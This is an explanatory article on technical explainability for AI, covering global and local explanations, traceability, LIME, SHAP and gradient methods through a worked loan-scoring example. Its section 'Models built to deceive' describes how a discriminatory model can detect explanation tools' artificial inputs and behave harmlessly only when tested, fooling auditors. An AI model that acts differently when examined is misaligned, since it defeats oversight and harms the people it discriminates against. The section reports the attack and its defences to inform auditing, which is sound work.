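# Technical explainability tools for AI: global and local explanations, traceability and tracking of model decisions

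## What explainability requires of an AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is explainable if people can understand why it behaves as it does. People ask for explainability because AI systems now contribute to decisions about loans, medical diagnoses and prison sentences, and because many of these systems learn their behaviour from data rather than follow rules written by a programmer.

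Explainability was less of a problem in older systems. MYCIN, an early-1970s research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the hand-written rules that contributed to a diagnosis. The logic of such rule-based systems is by definition accessible from the code, as Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) point out in *Explainable AI techniques*, an article for the French data protection authority. From the mid-2010s, neural networks, which learn from large volumes of data, overtook rule-based systems in handling text, sound and video. Explainable AI (XAI) emerged as a research field in response and produced about 5,500 papers in 2024.

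A demand for explainability usually includes several requirements. People may want to know whether the system's outputs are correct (accuracy), where an output came from (traceability), what the system has been doing since it went into use (tracking), how it decides in general (a global explanation) or why it produced a particular output (a local explanation). These requirements need different tools, and a system can meet one while failing the rest.

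### Models, features and predictions

Much of the basic vocabulary comes from the joint standards of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). Their *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something, such as a process or a body of data. In machine learning, the model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function's behaviour reflects the data. The trained model turns an input into an output, such as a score, a class or a text.

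The model's primary output is called a prediction, even when it doesn't concern the future, as with a translation or a diagnosis of last week's power failure. A feature is one measurable property of the input. The model has access only to the features of the person or thing in question, and these may differ from what a user typed in, since software often processes the raw entries first.

A small loan-scoring model, invented for illustration, shows all of this at a size that fits on a page. It has three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a high income, whether the applicant has high debt, and whether the applicant has missed a payment. Each feature takes the value 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the model computes

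score = 50 + 20 × income − 10 × debt − 15 × missed − 10 × (debt × missed)

The last term applies only to applicants with both high debt and a missed payment. Together, the two problems lower their score by 35 points, 10 more than the sum of their separate effects. The lender approves every score of 50 or more. Three yes/no features allow eight types of applicant, all equally common.

| High income | High debt | Missed payment | Score | Decision |
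|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 50 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 70 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 40 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 35 | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | 60 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 55 | approve |
| no | yes | yes | 15 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 35 | refuse |

Ana, an applicant, belongs to the type in the last row. She has a high income, high debt and a missed payment, scores 35, and is refused. The average score across the eight types is 45, which can serve as a baseline, or reference point, for measuring how Ana's features affected her score. Her score is 10 points below that average and 15 points below the approval threshold.

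### Why a visible model can still be opaque

The loan formula contains five numbers, and anyone can state what each of them does. A missed payment subtracts 15 points, or 25 for someone who also has high debt. Even a reader who can inspect every parameter of a large model cannot say what each one does.

Berkouk and colleagues describe a network that scores how likely a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels is to contain the digit 0. The input has 784 features, one per pixel. Suppose the network's first layer has 100 units, each connected to every pixel. That layer alone would have 78,400 weights, and listing them would explain very little. Each unit multiplies the pixel values by its weights, adds up the results, applies a nonlinear function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The contribution of one weight to the final score therefore depends on the image and on many other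 weights. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), researchers know the general forms a network can take, but the functions between its layers are too complex for a human to interpret.

The size of an AI system also makes it harder to understand. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), people who are competent in principle to understand a machine may be unable to do so in practice, because no human could feasibly work through all its connections and weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even designers with full access to the learning process might not understand how their network learns, and concludes that the problem is more than a lack of access. The AI developer Anthropic trains large language models, yet the introduction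 to its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its interpretability researchers publish, says of these models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

The phrase "black box" can mean that a system is hidden or that it is unintelligible. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025), uses separate terms for the two. A closed box is a system from which an outsider can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box is a system that does not hold its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. A bank's secret loan formula is a closed box, even if the bank's own staff can read it easily. A neural network whose weights are all published is open but still opaque because, according to a note in the specification, a structure of millions of parameters is not usually an intelligible way of holding a decision process. Since publishing a model does not make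 it intelligible, much of the field works on post hoc explanations, which analysts build by examining a model after its training.

### Rationales and justifications

TS 6254 defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for a system's behaviour. Explainability therefore depends on the audience. The loan formula is explainable to a bank's analyst but perhaps not to Ana. The specification uses "explainability" as an umbrella term and does not distinguish it from "interpretability", although other writers do.

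A global explanation describes how a model determines its predictions in general, and a local explanation describes how it determined a single prediction. The loan model's formula is a global explanation. Working through it for Ana gives a local one: she starts at 50, her income raises her to 70, her debt lowers her to 60, her missed payment to 45, and the combination of debt and missed payment to 35. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) make the same point about regression models in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The coefficients explain the output for all inputs, and with one person's values filled in, they explain that person's output. Even in this small example, the formula does not determine how to divide the final 10 points, which belong to debt and missed payment jointly, so anyone who wants a single number for each feature must choose a split.

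The specification's most important distinction is between rationales and justifications, two kinds of reason an explanation can give. A rationale is information, or an analysis of it, "based on which decisions are made". A rationale for a single decision names one or more causes that affected the decision process. A justification is information sufficient for choosing the decision, whether or not that information affected the process.

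Suppose Ana had also gone bankrupt two years ago. The loan model has no feature for bankruptcy, so it did not affect her score. A loan officer could still cite the bankruptcy as ample ground for refusing her. That would be a justification, and possibly a good one, but it would not explain why the model gave her 35. The rationale for that score is her debt and her missed payment. The difference matters in practice because successfully contesting the bankruptcy record would not change Ana's score.

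ISO/IEC define an explanation as a rationale or justification expressed in a way that humans can understand. A statement can meet this definition without describing anything the model did. Other bodies use a narrower notion. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, describes a "rationale explanation" as one that gives the reasons that led to a decision. The narrower notion is the useful one for anyone who wants to check, contest or repair a model, because a justification can be sound even when the model decided on different grounds.

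### NIST's four principles

The report by Phillips and colleagues comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States government's measurement institute. It sets out four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable and notes that some systems may not need explanations.

The explanation principle requires only that a system deliver or contain evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, so even a false or unreadable explanation would satisfy it. The "meaningful" principle adds that the intended recipients must understand the explanation, and whether they do will depend on their role, prior knowledge and purpose. Explanation accuracy requires the explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. Knowledge limits, the fourth principle, requires a system to operate only under the conditions its designers intended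 and only when it is sufficiently confident in its answer. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies birds. It should report that it finds no bird in a photograph of an apple, and that a blurred photograph of a bird is too poor to identify the species. The loan model has no such safeguard. If a clerk leaves the income field blank and the software records a 0, the model will return a score as if the applicant had a low income.

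Explanation accuracy is different from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement is right. A system can have one without the other. If Ana would have repaid her loan in full, the refusal was a mistake, but a letter saying that her debt and missed payment lowered her score would still explain it accurately. If she would have defaulted, the refusal was correct, but a letter blaming a low income would be false, because her income is high and added 20 points. Researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy long before 2021, but they were still developing measures of explanation accuracy, also known as faithfulness, when Phillips and colleagues wrote. One such measure involves deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes.

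An explanation can match all of a model's decisions and still be unfaithful to how the model works. ISO/IEC use a separate term, behavioural accuracy, for the agreement between the decisions an explanation would lead to and those the system makes. For example, the loan model could be explained as a counting rule: high income is one mark in favour, high debt and a missed payment are one mark each against, and the applicant is approved unless the marks against outnumber the marks in favour. This rule reproduces all eight decisions in the table, so its behavioural accuracy is perfect, but it wrongly treats high debt and a missed payment as equally serious. If the lender lowered the threshold to 40, the model would approve an applicant whose only mark was high debt and reject one whose only mark was a missed payment, but the counting rule cannot distinguish between them.

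Accuracy and intelligibility can also conflict. A complete description of a model's processing may be useless to most readers, and a short one leaves things out. Phillips and colleagues allow the level of detail to vary with the audience, much as a neuroscientist describes the same finding differently to a colleague and to an undergraduate. TS 6254 goes further and accepts that an explanation for an end user can favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This needs care, because an explanation can be easy to follow and still be false. If Ana is told that her debt and her missed payment lowered her score, the explanation is true, although it omits the extra penalty for having both. An explanation that the model counts marks for and against her would be just as easy to follow but false.

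### The five requirements and who asks for them

Different people need different explanations of the same system, and one person may need different explanations at different times. TS 6254 gives the example of a judge who must first decide whether to use an automated tool for assessing bail risk in upcoming cases, and who later wants to know how far to rely on its score for one defendant. The judge needs a global explanation and evidence of accuracy for the first decision, and a local explanation for the second. A developer who can modify the system benefits from an explanation that refers to its internal workings, while a loan applicant benefits more from one about things she can understand and change.

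| Requirement | Question | Who typically asks | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the outputs correct, and are the explanations faithful? | Developers and evaluators | Do applicants like Ana in fact fail to repay? |
| Local explanation | Why this output? | The person affected, or the professional handling the case | Why did Ana score 35? |
| Global explanation | How does the model decide in general? | Developers, regulators and prospective users | What does a missed payment usually cost? |
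| Traceability | Which data, code, model version and people produced this output? | Auditors and investigators | Which version of the formula scored her, and who approved it? |
| Tracking | What has the system been doing while in use? | Operators and supervisors | Has the share of refusals risen since spring? |

Not everyone would place all five under one heading. TS 6254 excludes transparency from explainability, and it defines transparency to include information about data sources and procedures, which is much of what traceability supplies. Phillips and colleagues define explainability more broadly. In their account, an explanation may concern a system's process as well as its output, and the process includes documentation and information about the data behind the system. Guidelines from the European research project PANELFIT treat traceability and explainability as separate principles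 within a single requirement. They note that traceability assists explainability, because a record of how a system reached a decision helps people find out why the decision was wrong.

Industry usage is even looser. IBM's *What is explainable AI?* (2023), an introductory page updated in February 2026, divides the techniques into prediction accuracy, traceability and "decision understanding", which means educating the staff who work with the AI. Under prediction accuracy it lists LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input, and under traceability it lists DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of a network's neurons with their activity on a reference input. Both methods produce local explanations. LIME does not measure how often a model is right, and DeepLIFT traces links between neurons, not back to the training data or the people responsible.

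Sorting tools by what they produce keeps the terms distinct. Decision accuracy is how often the outputs are correct, and faithfulness is how correctly an explanation reflects what the model does. Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the data, code, model version and people behind it, and tracking is the continuing record of what the system does in use. These distinctions matter when something goes wrong. A local explanation will show that Ana's missed payment lowered her score by 15 points, but it will read the same whether an analyst derived that figure from years of repayment data or a programmer typed it by mistake. To find out which, an investigator needs a record of who set the number, when, and from what data.

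## Explaining one decision by varying its inputs

An analyst who cannot make sense of a model's parameters can still change some of an applicant's features, run the model again and see how the score changes. Explanation methods that work this way are model-agnostic. They need only a way to submit inputs and receive outputs, so they work whether the model's parameters are inaccessible or just too hard to interpret. The best known are LIME and SHAP. Both produce feature attributions, which are numbers that estimate how much each feature contributed to the output. These numbers depend on what the analyst compares the applicant with, so a reader who doesn't know the comparison can easily misread them.

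### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). A model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near one input, much as a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the original model's behaviour near that input and presents the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

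LIME starts by generating neighbours of the input, altering some of its features at random. It runs the original model on every neighbour and records the outputs. It then gives each neighbour a weight, which is larger the closer the neighbour is to the original input, and fits a linear model to the weighted results. In symbols, the explanation of input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

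Here f is the original model, g is a candidate surrogate from a family G of simple models, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to infinity for any surrogate that uses more than K features, which keeps the explanation short. L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model near x:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

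The sum runs over the neighbours z. D is the distance from x, σ is the width of the neighbourhood, and z′ describes the neighbour in yes/no features that a person can understand. For a text, each feature is whether a particular word is present, and for an image, whether LIME has kept or greyed out a patch of similar pixels.

The loan model has only eight types of applicant, so all eight can serve as Ana's neighbours and no sampling is needed. Let D² be the number of features in which an applicant differs from Ana, and let σ be 1.

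| Features changed | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| none (Ana) | 35 | 1.00 |
| income | 15 | 0.37 |
| debt | 55 | 0.37 |
| missed payment | 60 | 0.37 |
| income, debt | 35 | 0.14 |
| income, missed payment | 40 | 0.14 |
| debt, missed payment | 70 | 0.14 |
| all three | 50 | 0.05 |

Fitting a linear model to these rows gives coefficients of +20 for income, −17.3 for debt and −22.3 for a missed payment. Debt lowers the score by 10 points for an applicant with no missed payment and by 20 points for an applicant with one, but the linear surrogate has no term for the combination, so its single coefficient for debt falls between the two.

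The surrogate's debt coefficient depends on the width of the neighbourhood. With a very wide neighbourhood, all eight applicants count almost equally. Half of them have missed a payment, so the coefficient approaches −15. With a very narrow one, only Ana and the applicants who differ from her in a single feature have any real influence, and the coefficient approaches −20, the effect of debt on the score of someone who has missed a payment. The narrow figure better describes the effect of debt for Ana, while the wide one is closer to its effect for applicants in general. The wide surrogate also gives Ana 37.5 points instead of 35, because LIME does not require the surrogate to match the model at the input being explained.

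LIME can reveal mistakes that can't be seen from a classifier's accuracy alone. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a separate collection of web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

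In another test, LIME's developers deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had all taken a machine learning course, so the result may not carry over to people without that training, such as loan applicants.

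Ribeiro and colleagues also described cases that LIME cannot handle. If a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro, no selection of patches will explain why, because every patch has that tone. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful to it.

### Shapley values: dividing a score among features

Instead of fitting a line, one can choose a rule for dividing the score among the features. Lloyd Shapley proposed such a rule in the early 1950s for cooperative games whose players must share their winnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to machine learning under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The features are the players, and the amount to share is the difference between the model's output and a baseline.

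One way to measure each feature's contribution to Ana's score is to reveal her features one at a time and record how the best guess of her score changes. The first guess is the average score, 45. Her high income raises it to 55, the average for high-income applicants, so income contributes +10. Her debt then lowers it to 47.5, a contribution of −7.5, and her missed payment lowers it to 35, a contribution of −12.5. These contributions can change with the order, because much of the joint penalty for debt and a missed payment is assigned to whichever is revealed later. Shapley's rule therefore averages each feature's contribution over every possible order.

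| Order of learning | Income | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, missed | +10 | −7.5 | −12.5 |
| income, missed, debt | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| debt, income, missed | +10 | −7.5 | −12.5 |
| debt, missed, income | +10 | −7.5 | −12.5 |
| missed, income, debt | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| missed, debt, income | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +10 | −8.75 | −11.25 |

The three averages sum to −10, which is exactly the gap between Ana's 35 and the baseline of 45.

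The general formula groups together the orders that give the same result. Let F be the set of all M features, and let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ F without i of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second is the change in the guess when i joins them. For Ana's debt, the sets S are the empty set, income alone, missed payment alone, and both, with shares of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The changes are −7.5, −7.5, −10 and −10, and their sum weighted by these shares is again −8.75.

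The case for this rule rests on a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that assign one number to each feature and add the numbers up, and they require three properties:

- Local accuracy: the baseline and the contributions add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input receives zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's contribution does not fall.

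Only Shapley values have all three. LIME's wide surrogate, which gave Ana 37.5 points, violates local accuracy.

Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with human judgement. In one test, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. The way people divided the credit for the score of 2 matched SHAP much better than LIME. The test had only 30 participants and used a very simple model, so it is stronger evidence that SHAP's rule for dividing credit is fair than that the rule is useful for complex models.

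### The choice of baseline

A Shapley value is meaningful only relative to a baseline. Suppose Ana, who scored 35, wants to know why a colleague scored 70. The colleague has the same high income but no high debt and no missed payment. With the colleague as the baseline, features that are still unknown take the colleague's values instead of an average. Ana's income contributes 0 because the colleague's is the same. Debt lowers the score by 10 if it comes first and by 20 if it follows the missed payment, so its average contribution is −15. The missed payment's contribution, calculated the same way, is −20. The total is −35, the difference between the two scores.

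Both sets of numbers are correct. The values +10, −8.75 and −11.25 explain why Ana scored lower than the average applicant, and 0, −15 and −20 explain why she scored lower than her colleague. Income contributes +10 in the first set and 0 in the second because Ana earns more than the average applicant but no more than her colleague.

The choice also gives whoever writes the explanation some room to manipulate it. If Ana is compared with an applicant who has a low income, high debt and a missed payment, and who scores 15, her contributions are +20, 0 and 0. The arithmetic would be correct, but the explanation would leave out both of the problems that led to her refusal.

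LIME's coefficients need equally careful interpretation. Its −17.3 for debt estimates how much the model's output falls when an applicant goes from not having high debt to having it. The Shapley value of −8.75 is smaller in magnitude largely because half of the applicants in the average already have high debt.

### The cost of exact Shapley values

The formula needs v(S) for every set of features. Three features form 8 sets, but 30 form more than a billion, and each v(S) is an average over many runs of the model. Software therefore estimates the values or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

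KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, runs the model on a sample of the sets and fits a linear regression to the results, as LIME does. The difference is in the weights. LIME's designers chose their weights by judgement, whereas Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular weighting makes the regression return Shapley values:

weight of S = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)]

C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the regression to match the baseline and the model's output exactly. With ten features, a set of one or nine features gets a weight of 0.1, and a set of five gets about 0.0014. The smallest and largest sets get the most weight because they show what a feature does almost alone or when almost all the others are known. For Ana, the six sets other than the empty and full ones all get the same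 weight, and the regression returns +10, −8.75 and −11.25. In tests on two decision trees, KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and other colleagues developed later, avoids sampling for models made of decision trees. A decision tree sends each input through a series of splits to an endpoint that holds a score. To find v(S), the algorithm follows Ana's branch wherever a split uses a feature in S. At every other split, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of the training data that went each way. If the loan model were a tree and only Ana's debt were known, the algorithm would average the four endpoints with high debt (60, 35, 40 and 15) to get 37.5. TreeSHAP handles all the sets in a single pass through the tree, so the work grows with the size of the tree and not with the number of sets. Because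 it is exact and fast, analysts can run it on every applicant and average the results into a global explanation.

### Correlated features

In the loan example, all eight types of applicant are equally common, so knowing one feature reveals nothing about the others. Real features are usually correlated, which leaves two ways to fill in the unknown ones. An interventional calculation draws them from the whole population, while a conditional calculation draws them only from people who share the known features.

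Suppose the lender also records whether it has sent an applicant a reminder letter, which it sends if and only if the applicant has missed a payment. The model does not use this record. In an interventional calculation, the letter contributes 0 and the contributions of Ana's other inputs stay the same. In a conditional calculation, knowing about the letter reveals the missed payment, so the two inputs share the credit at about −5.4 each, and the contribution of debt changes to about −9.2.

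The interventional figures are the right ones for finding out which inputs the model uses. However, calculating them involves running the model on impossible cases, such as an applicant with a reminder letter and no missed payment, and a complex model may behave strangely on them. The conditional figures show what each piece of information reveals about the score, which might interest a regulator who suspects that scores track a characteristic that isn't one of the model's inputs. But they give credit to features the model doesn't use, and calculating them requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally but offer the assumption of independent features as a way to simplify the calculation, so a result labelled "SHAP" can come from either approach.

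### Contributions from combinations

A single number per feature also hides the joint penalty for debt and a missed payment. Shapley interaction methods give combinations of features their own contributions. Compared with the colleague who scored 70, debt alone takes Ana to 60, a missed payment alone to 55, and both together to 35. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the separate effects:

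35 − 60 − 55 + 70 = −10

Ana's explanation then becomes −10 for debt, −15 for the missed payment and −10 for having both, which matches the terms of the loan formula. When more than two features differ, the method averages this calculation over sets of the other features.

Interactions between features are hard to estimate because there are so many possible combinations. An input with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, before counting groups of three or more. SPEX, a 2025 method for large inputs such as long texts, assumes that only a small fraction of the possible interactions matter and searches only for those. That assumption fails when many small interactions matter together.

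### Unstable and ill-fitting surrogates

LIME draws its neighbours at random, so two runs on the same model and applicant can give different explanations. A small example with four draws per run shows this. If a run draws Ana and the three applicants who each differ from her in one feature, the surrogate's coefficient for debt is −20. If it draws Ana, the colleague, an applicant with high income and high debt but no missed payment, and an applicant with a "no" for every feature, the coefficient is −10.

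Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because distant neighbours carry little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Drawing more neighbours makes the results more stable. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the draws, only reproduces the same arbitrary result.

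Drawing more samples does not help if the neighbourhood is too wide or the model is nonlinear within it. LIME's default width is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider too large to be local. Their method, HF-LIME, samples only from a region around the input, instead of sampling widely and giving distant neighbours less weight. It also replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a piecewise-linear one, which can change slope at certain points. For example, if extra income helped an applicant only up to some level, the surrogate could rise until income reached that level and then stay flat.

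Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on five datasets with three types of classifier. They measured how much each surrogate's predicted probabilities differed from the classifier's at 50,000 points around the input. HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average, and 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method with the same kind of sampling but a linear surrogate. With a random forest on wine data at LIME's default width, the errors were 0.376 for LIME, 0.124 for LEMON and 0.065 for HF-LIME. Most of the gain in that case came from better sampling rather than the more flexible surrogate. The comparison measures only fit, and a surrogate with several slopes per feature is harder to explain to an applicant than one with a single slope per feature.

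### Models built to deceive

LIME and SHAP can also be fooled because they rely on unrealistic inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical company that wants to deploy a discriminatory model and must let regulators examine it. Artificial neighbours often look quite different from real people, so a model that can recognise them can discriminate against real applicants and decide on harmless grounds whenever the input looks like a test.

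Slack and colleagues built such models on data about criminal defendants, crime in different communities, and German loan applicants. The underlying classifiers decided by race or gender alone, but once they were disguised, the explanations usually ranked a harmless feature first. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. SHAP's contributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so it tended to spread credit over several features and was less likely to hide the sensitive one completely. The deception also depended on how well the model distinguished artificial inputs from real ones.

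*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against these attacks. Making the artificial inputs more realistic should also help, since the attacks work only if the model can distinguish those inputs from real ones. For an auditor, the simplest safeguard is to compare the model's decisions on real cases between groups. The attacks change the explanations, but the model still treats real people of different groups differently, and this comparison would reveal that.

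### Whether Shapley values measure relevance

Even an exact Shapley value for a model that was not built to deceive can mislead. High debt and a missed payment together are enough for the loan model to refuse Ana, whatever her income. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the Shapley values for her refusal, measured against the average applicant, are +0.17 for income, −0.33 for debt and −0.33 for the missed payment. Income gets a positive value even though changing it alone could not have changed the decision.

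Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva turned this kind of mismatch into a general objection, first in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, a set of features that guarantees the prediction and contains no unnecessary features. For Ana's refusal, the only such set is debt and missed payment.

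Shapley values can give zero to the only relevant feature. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes/no features. If the first is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. Suppose both features are 1, so the first alone guarantees the output. Before either feature is known, the expected output is the average, 0.75. Learning the first feature at the start raises it by 0.25, to 1, while learning the first feature after the second lowers it from 1.25 to 1. These two changes cancel, so the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 0.25.

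*Explainability is Not a Game*, a 2024 article, gives a more everyday example in which a college predicts how many activities each student will join. It predicts one activity for every honours student. For an urban honours student in the sciences, honours status alone determines the prediction, but its Shapley value is 0, while the values for an urban home and for studying science are nonzero. If the predictions for non-honours arts students change from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, honours status becomes the top-ranked feature, even though the predictions for honours students stay the same.

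*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) measured how common such cases are by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions with four yes/no inputs and a yes/no output, each on all 16 combinations of inputs.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all inputs tested |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
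| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The figures per function look worse than the figures per input because a single bad input out of 16 counts against the whole function. Ana's income illustrates the most common problem, which is also the mildest. Still, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in a tenth of all explanations, which is too often to treat the ranking as a list of what decided the case.

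*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges that critics could object that the early examples may be rare and that they treated class labels as numbers. Létoffé and colleagues answer the second objection with a model whose inputs and output vary continuously, in which the only relevant feature again scores zero. They also quote defenders of SHAP who point to its "demonstrated effectiveness" and to the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper, though citations don't show that people who use a method interpret its results correctly.

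A better defence is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Relevance concerns which feature values are enough to guarantee this prediction, while a Shapley value measures how far a feature moves the expected output, on average, from a baseline. Ana's high income did count in her favour, and the +0.17 records that, even though it was not enough to get her application approved. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies by quoting an earlier claim for the method, that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" receives zero. That claim holds only for a feature that never changes the expected output, whatever else is known, and income does change the decision for other applicants. The objection therefore does not refute the mathematics, but it does refute the common reading that a zero means a feature did not matter and the largest value marks the deciding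 one.

*On Correcting SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps Shapley's rule but attributes the problem to the quantity that SHAP divides. It replaces the expected output v(S) with 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they do not. For Ana's refusal, this gives 0 to income and 0.5 each to debt and the missed payment. For her exact score of 35, which depends on all three features, it gives each of them one third. The corrected values are always zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones, but they do not show whether a feature helped or hurt.

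They are also hard to compute. For complex models, the nuSHAP software checks only whether a set of features guarantees the prediction within a sample of inputs. In the 2026 paper, Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, on a scale from 0 for no overlap among the top features to 1 for a perfect match. They report essentially no correlation, which is too sweeping, because the average overlap was 0 for images of handwritten digits, with hundreds of pixels as features, but 0.84 for a dataset of irises with only four features.

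## Explaining one decision from inside a neural network

LIME and SHAP need many runs of a model because they use only its outputs. An analyst who has a neural network's weights can instead work backwards from the output through the layers and calculate in one pass how the output responds to each input. Analysts mostly use this backward pass on image classifiers, where the inputs are pixels and the explanation is a heatmap laid over the image.

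A gradient calculation uses the weights, and some methods also use the activations, which are the numbers the network's units produce while processing an input. An auditor who can only submit inputs and read scores cannot use any of these methods. The methods also require an output that changes gradually with the inputs. A decision tree's score stays flat and then jumps at each split, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

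### Gradients and saliency maps

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. If the loan formula accepted fractions, Ana's score would change at a rate of +20 per unit of income, −20 per unit of debt and −25 per missed payment.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to make saliency maps of images. Close to a particular image I, a network's score for a class is roughly a linear function of the pixels:

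S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here w is the gradient at that image. A small change to a pixel moves the score most where w has the largest absolute value. One backward pass computes all of w. In a colour image, w has three values for each pixel, one per channel, and the saliency map shows the largest absolute value as brightness. Simonyan and colleagues used these maps to enter a 2013 object-finding competition and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network was trained only on whole-image labels, which did not give the objects' locations.

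However, a gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b:

f = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

A small network with inputs a and b can compute 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), where max(0, ·) is a common building block called a ReLU. The output is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when both are 1. When both are 1, 1 − a − b equals −1, and a small change in either input leaves it below zero, so the output stays at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, and a gradient-based saliency map would be blank even though the two inputs raised the output from 0 to 1. Removing one input at a time also fails to reveal their effect, because the output is still 1 when only a or only b is present. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of this kind to illustrate the problem,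 which it calls saturation.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient is zero at the end of the journey from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but it was not zero all the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The integrated gradient of feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

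As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that path, and the first bracket is the change in feature i from baseline to input.

In the example, the line from (0, 0) runs through the points (α, α), where the output is 1 − max(0, 1 − 2α). The gradient with respect to a is 1 up to α = ½ and 0 after that, so its average is ½. Since a changes by 1, its attribution is ½, and the same calculation gives ½ for b, which together account for the full rise from 0 to 1. Like Shapley values, integrated gradients always add up to the output's full difference from the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line.

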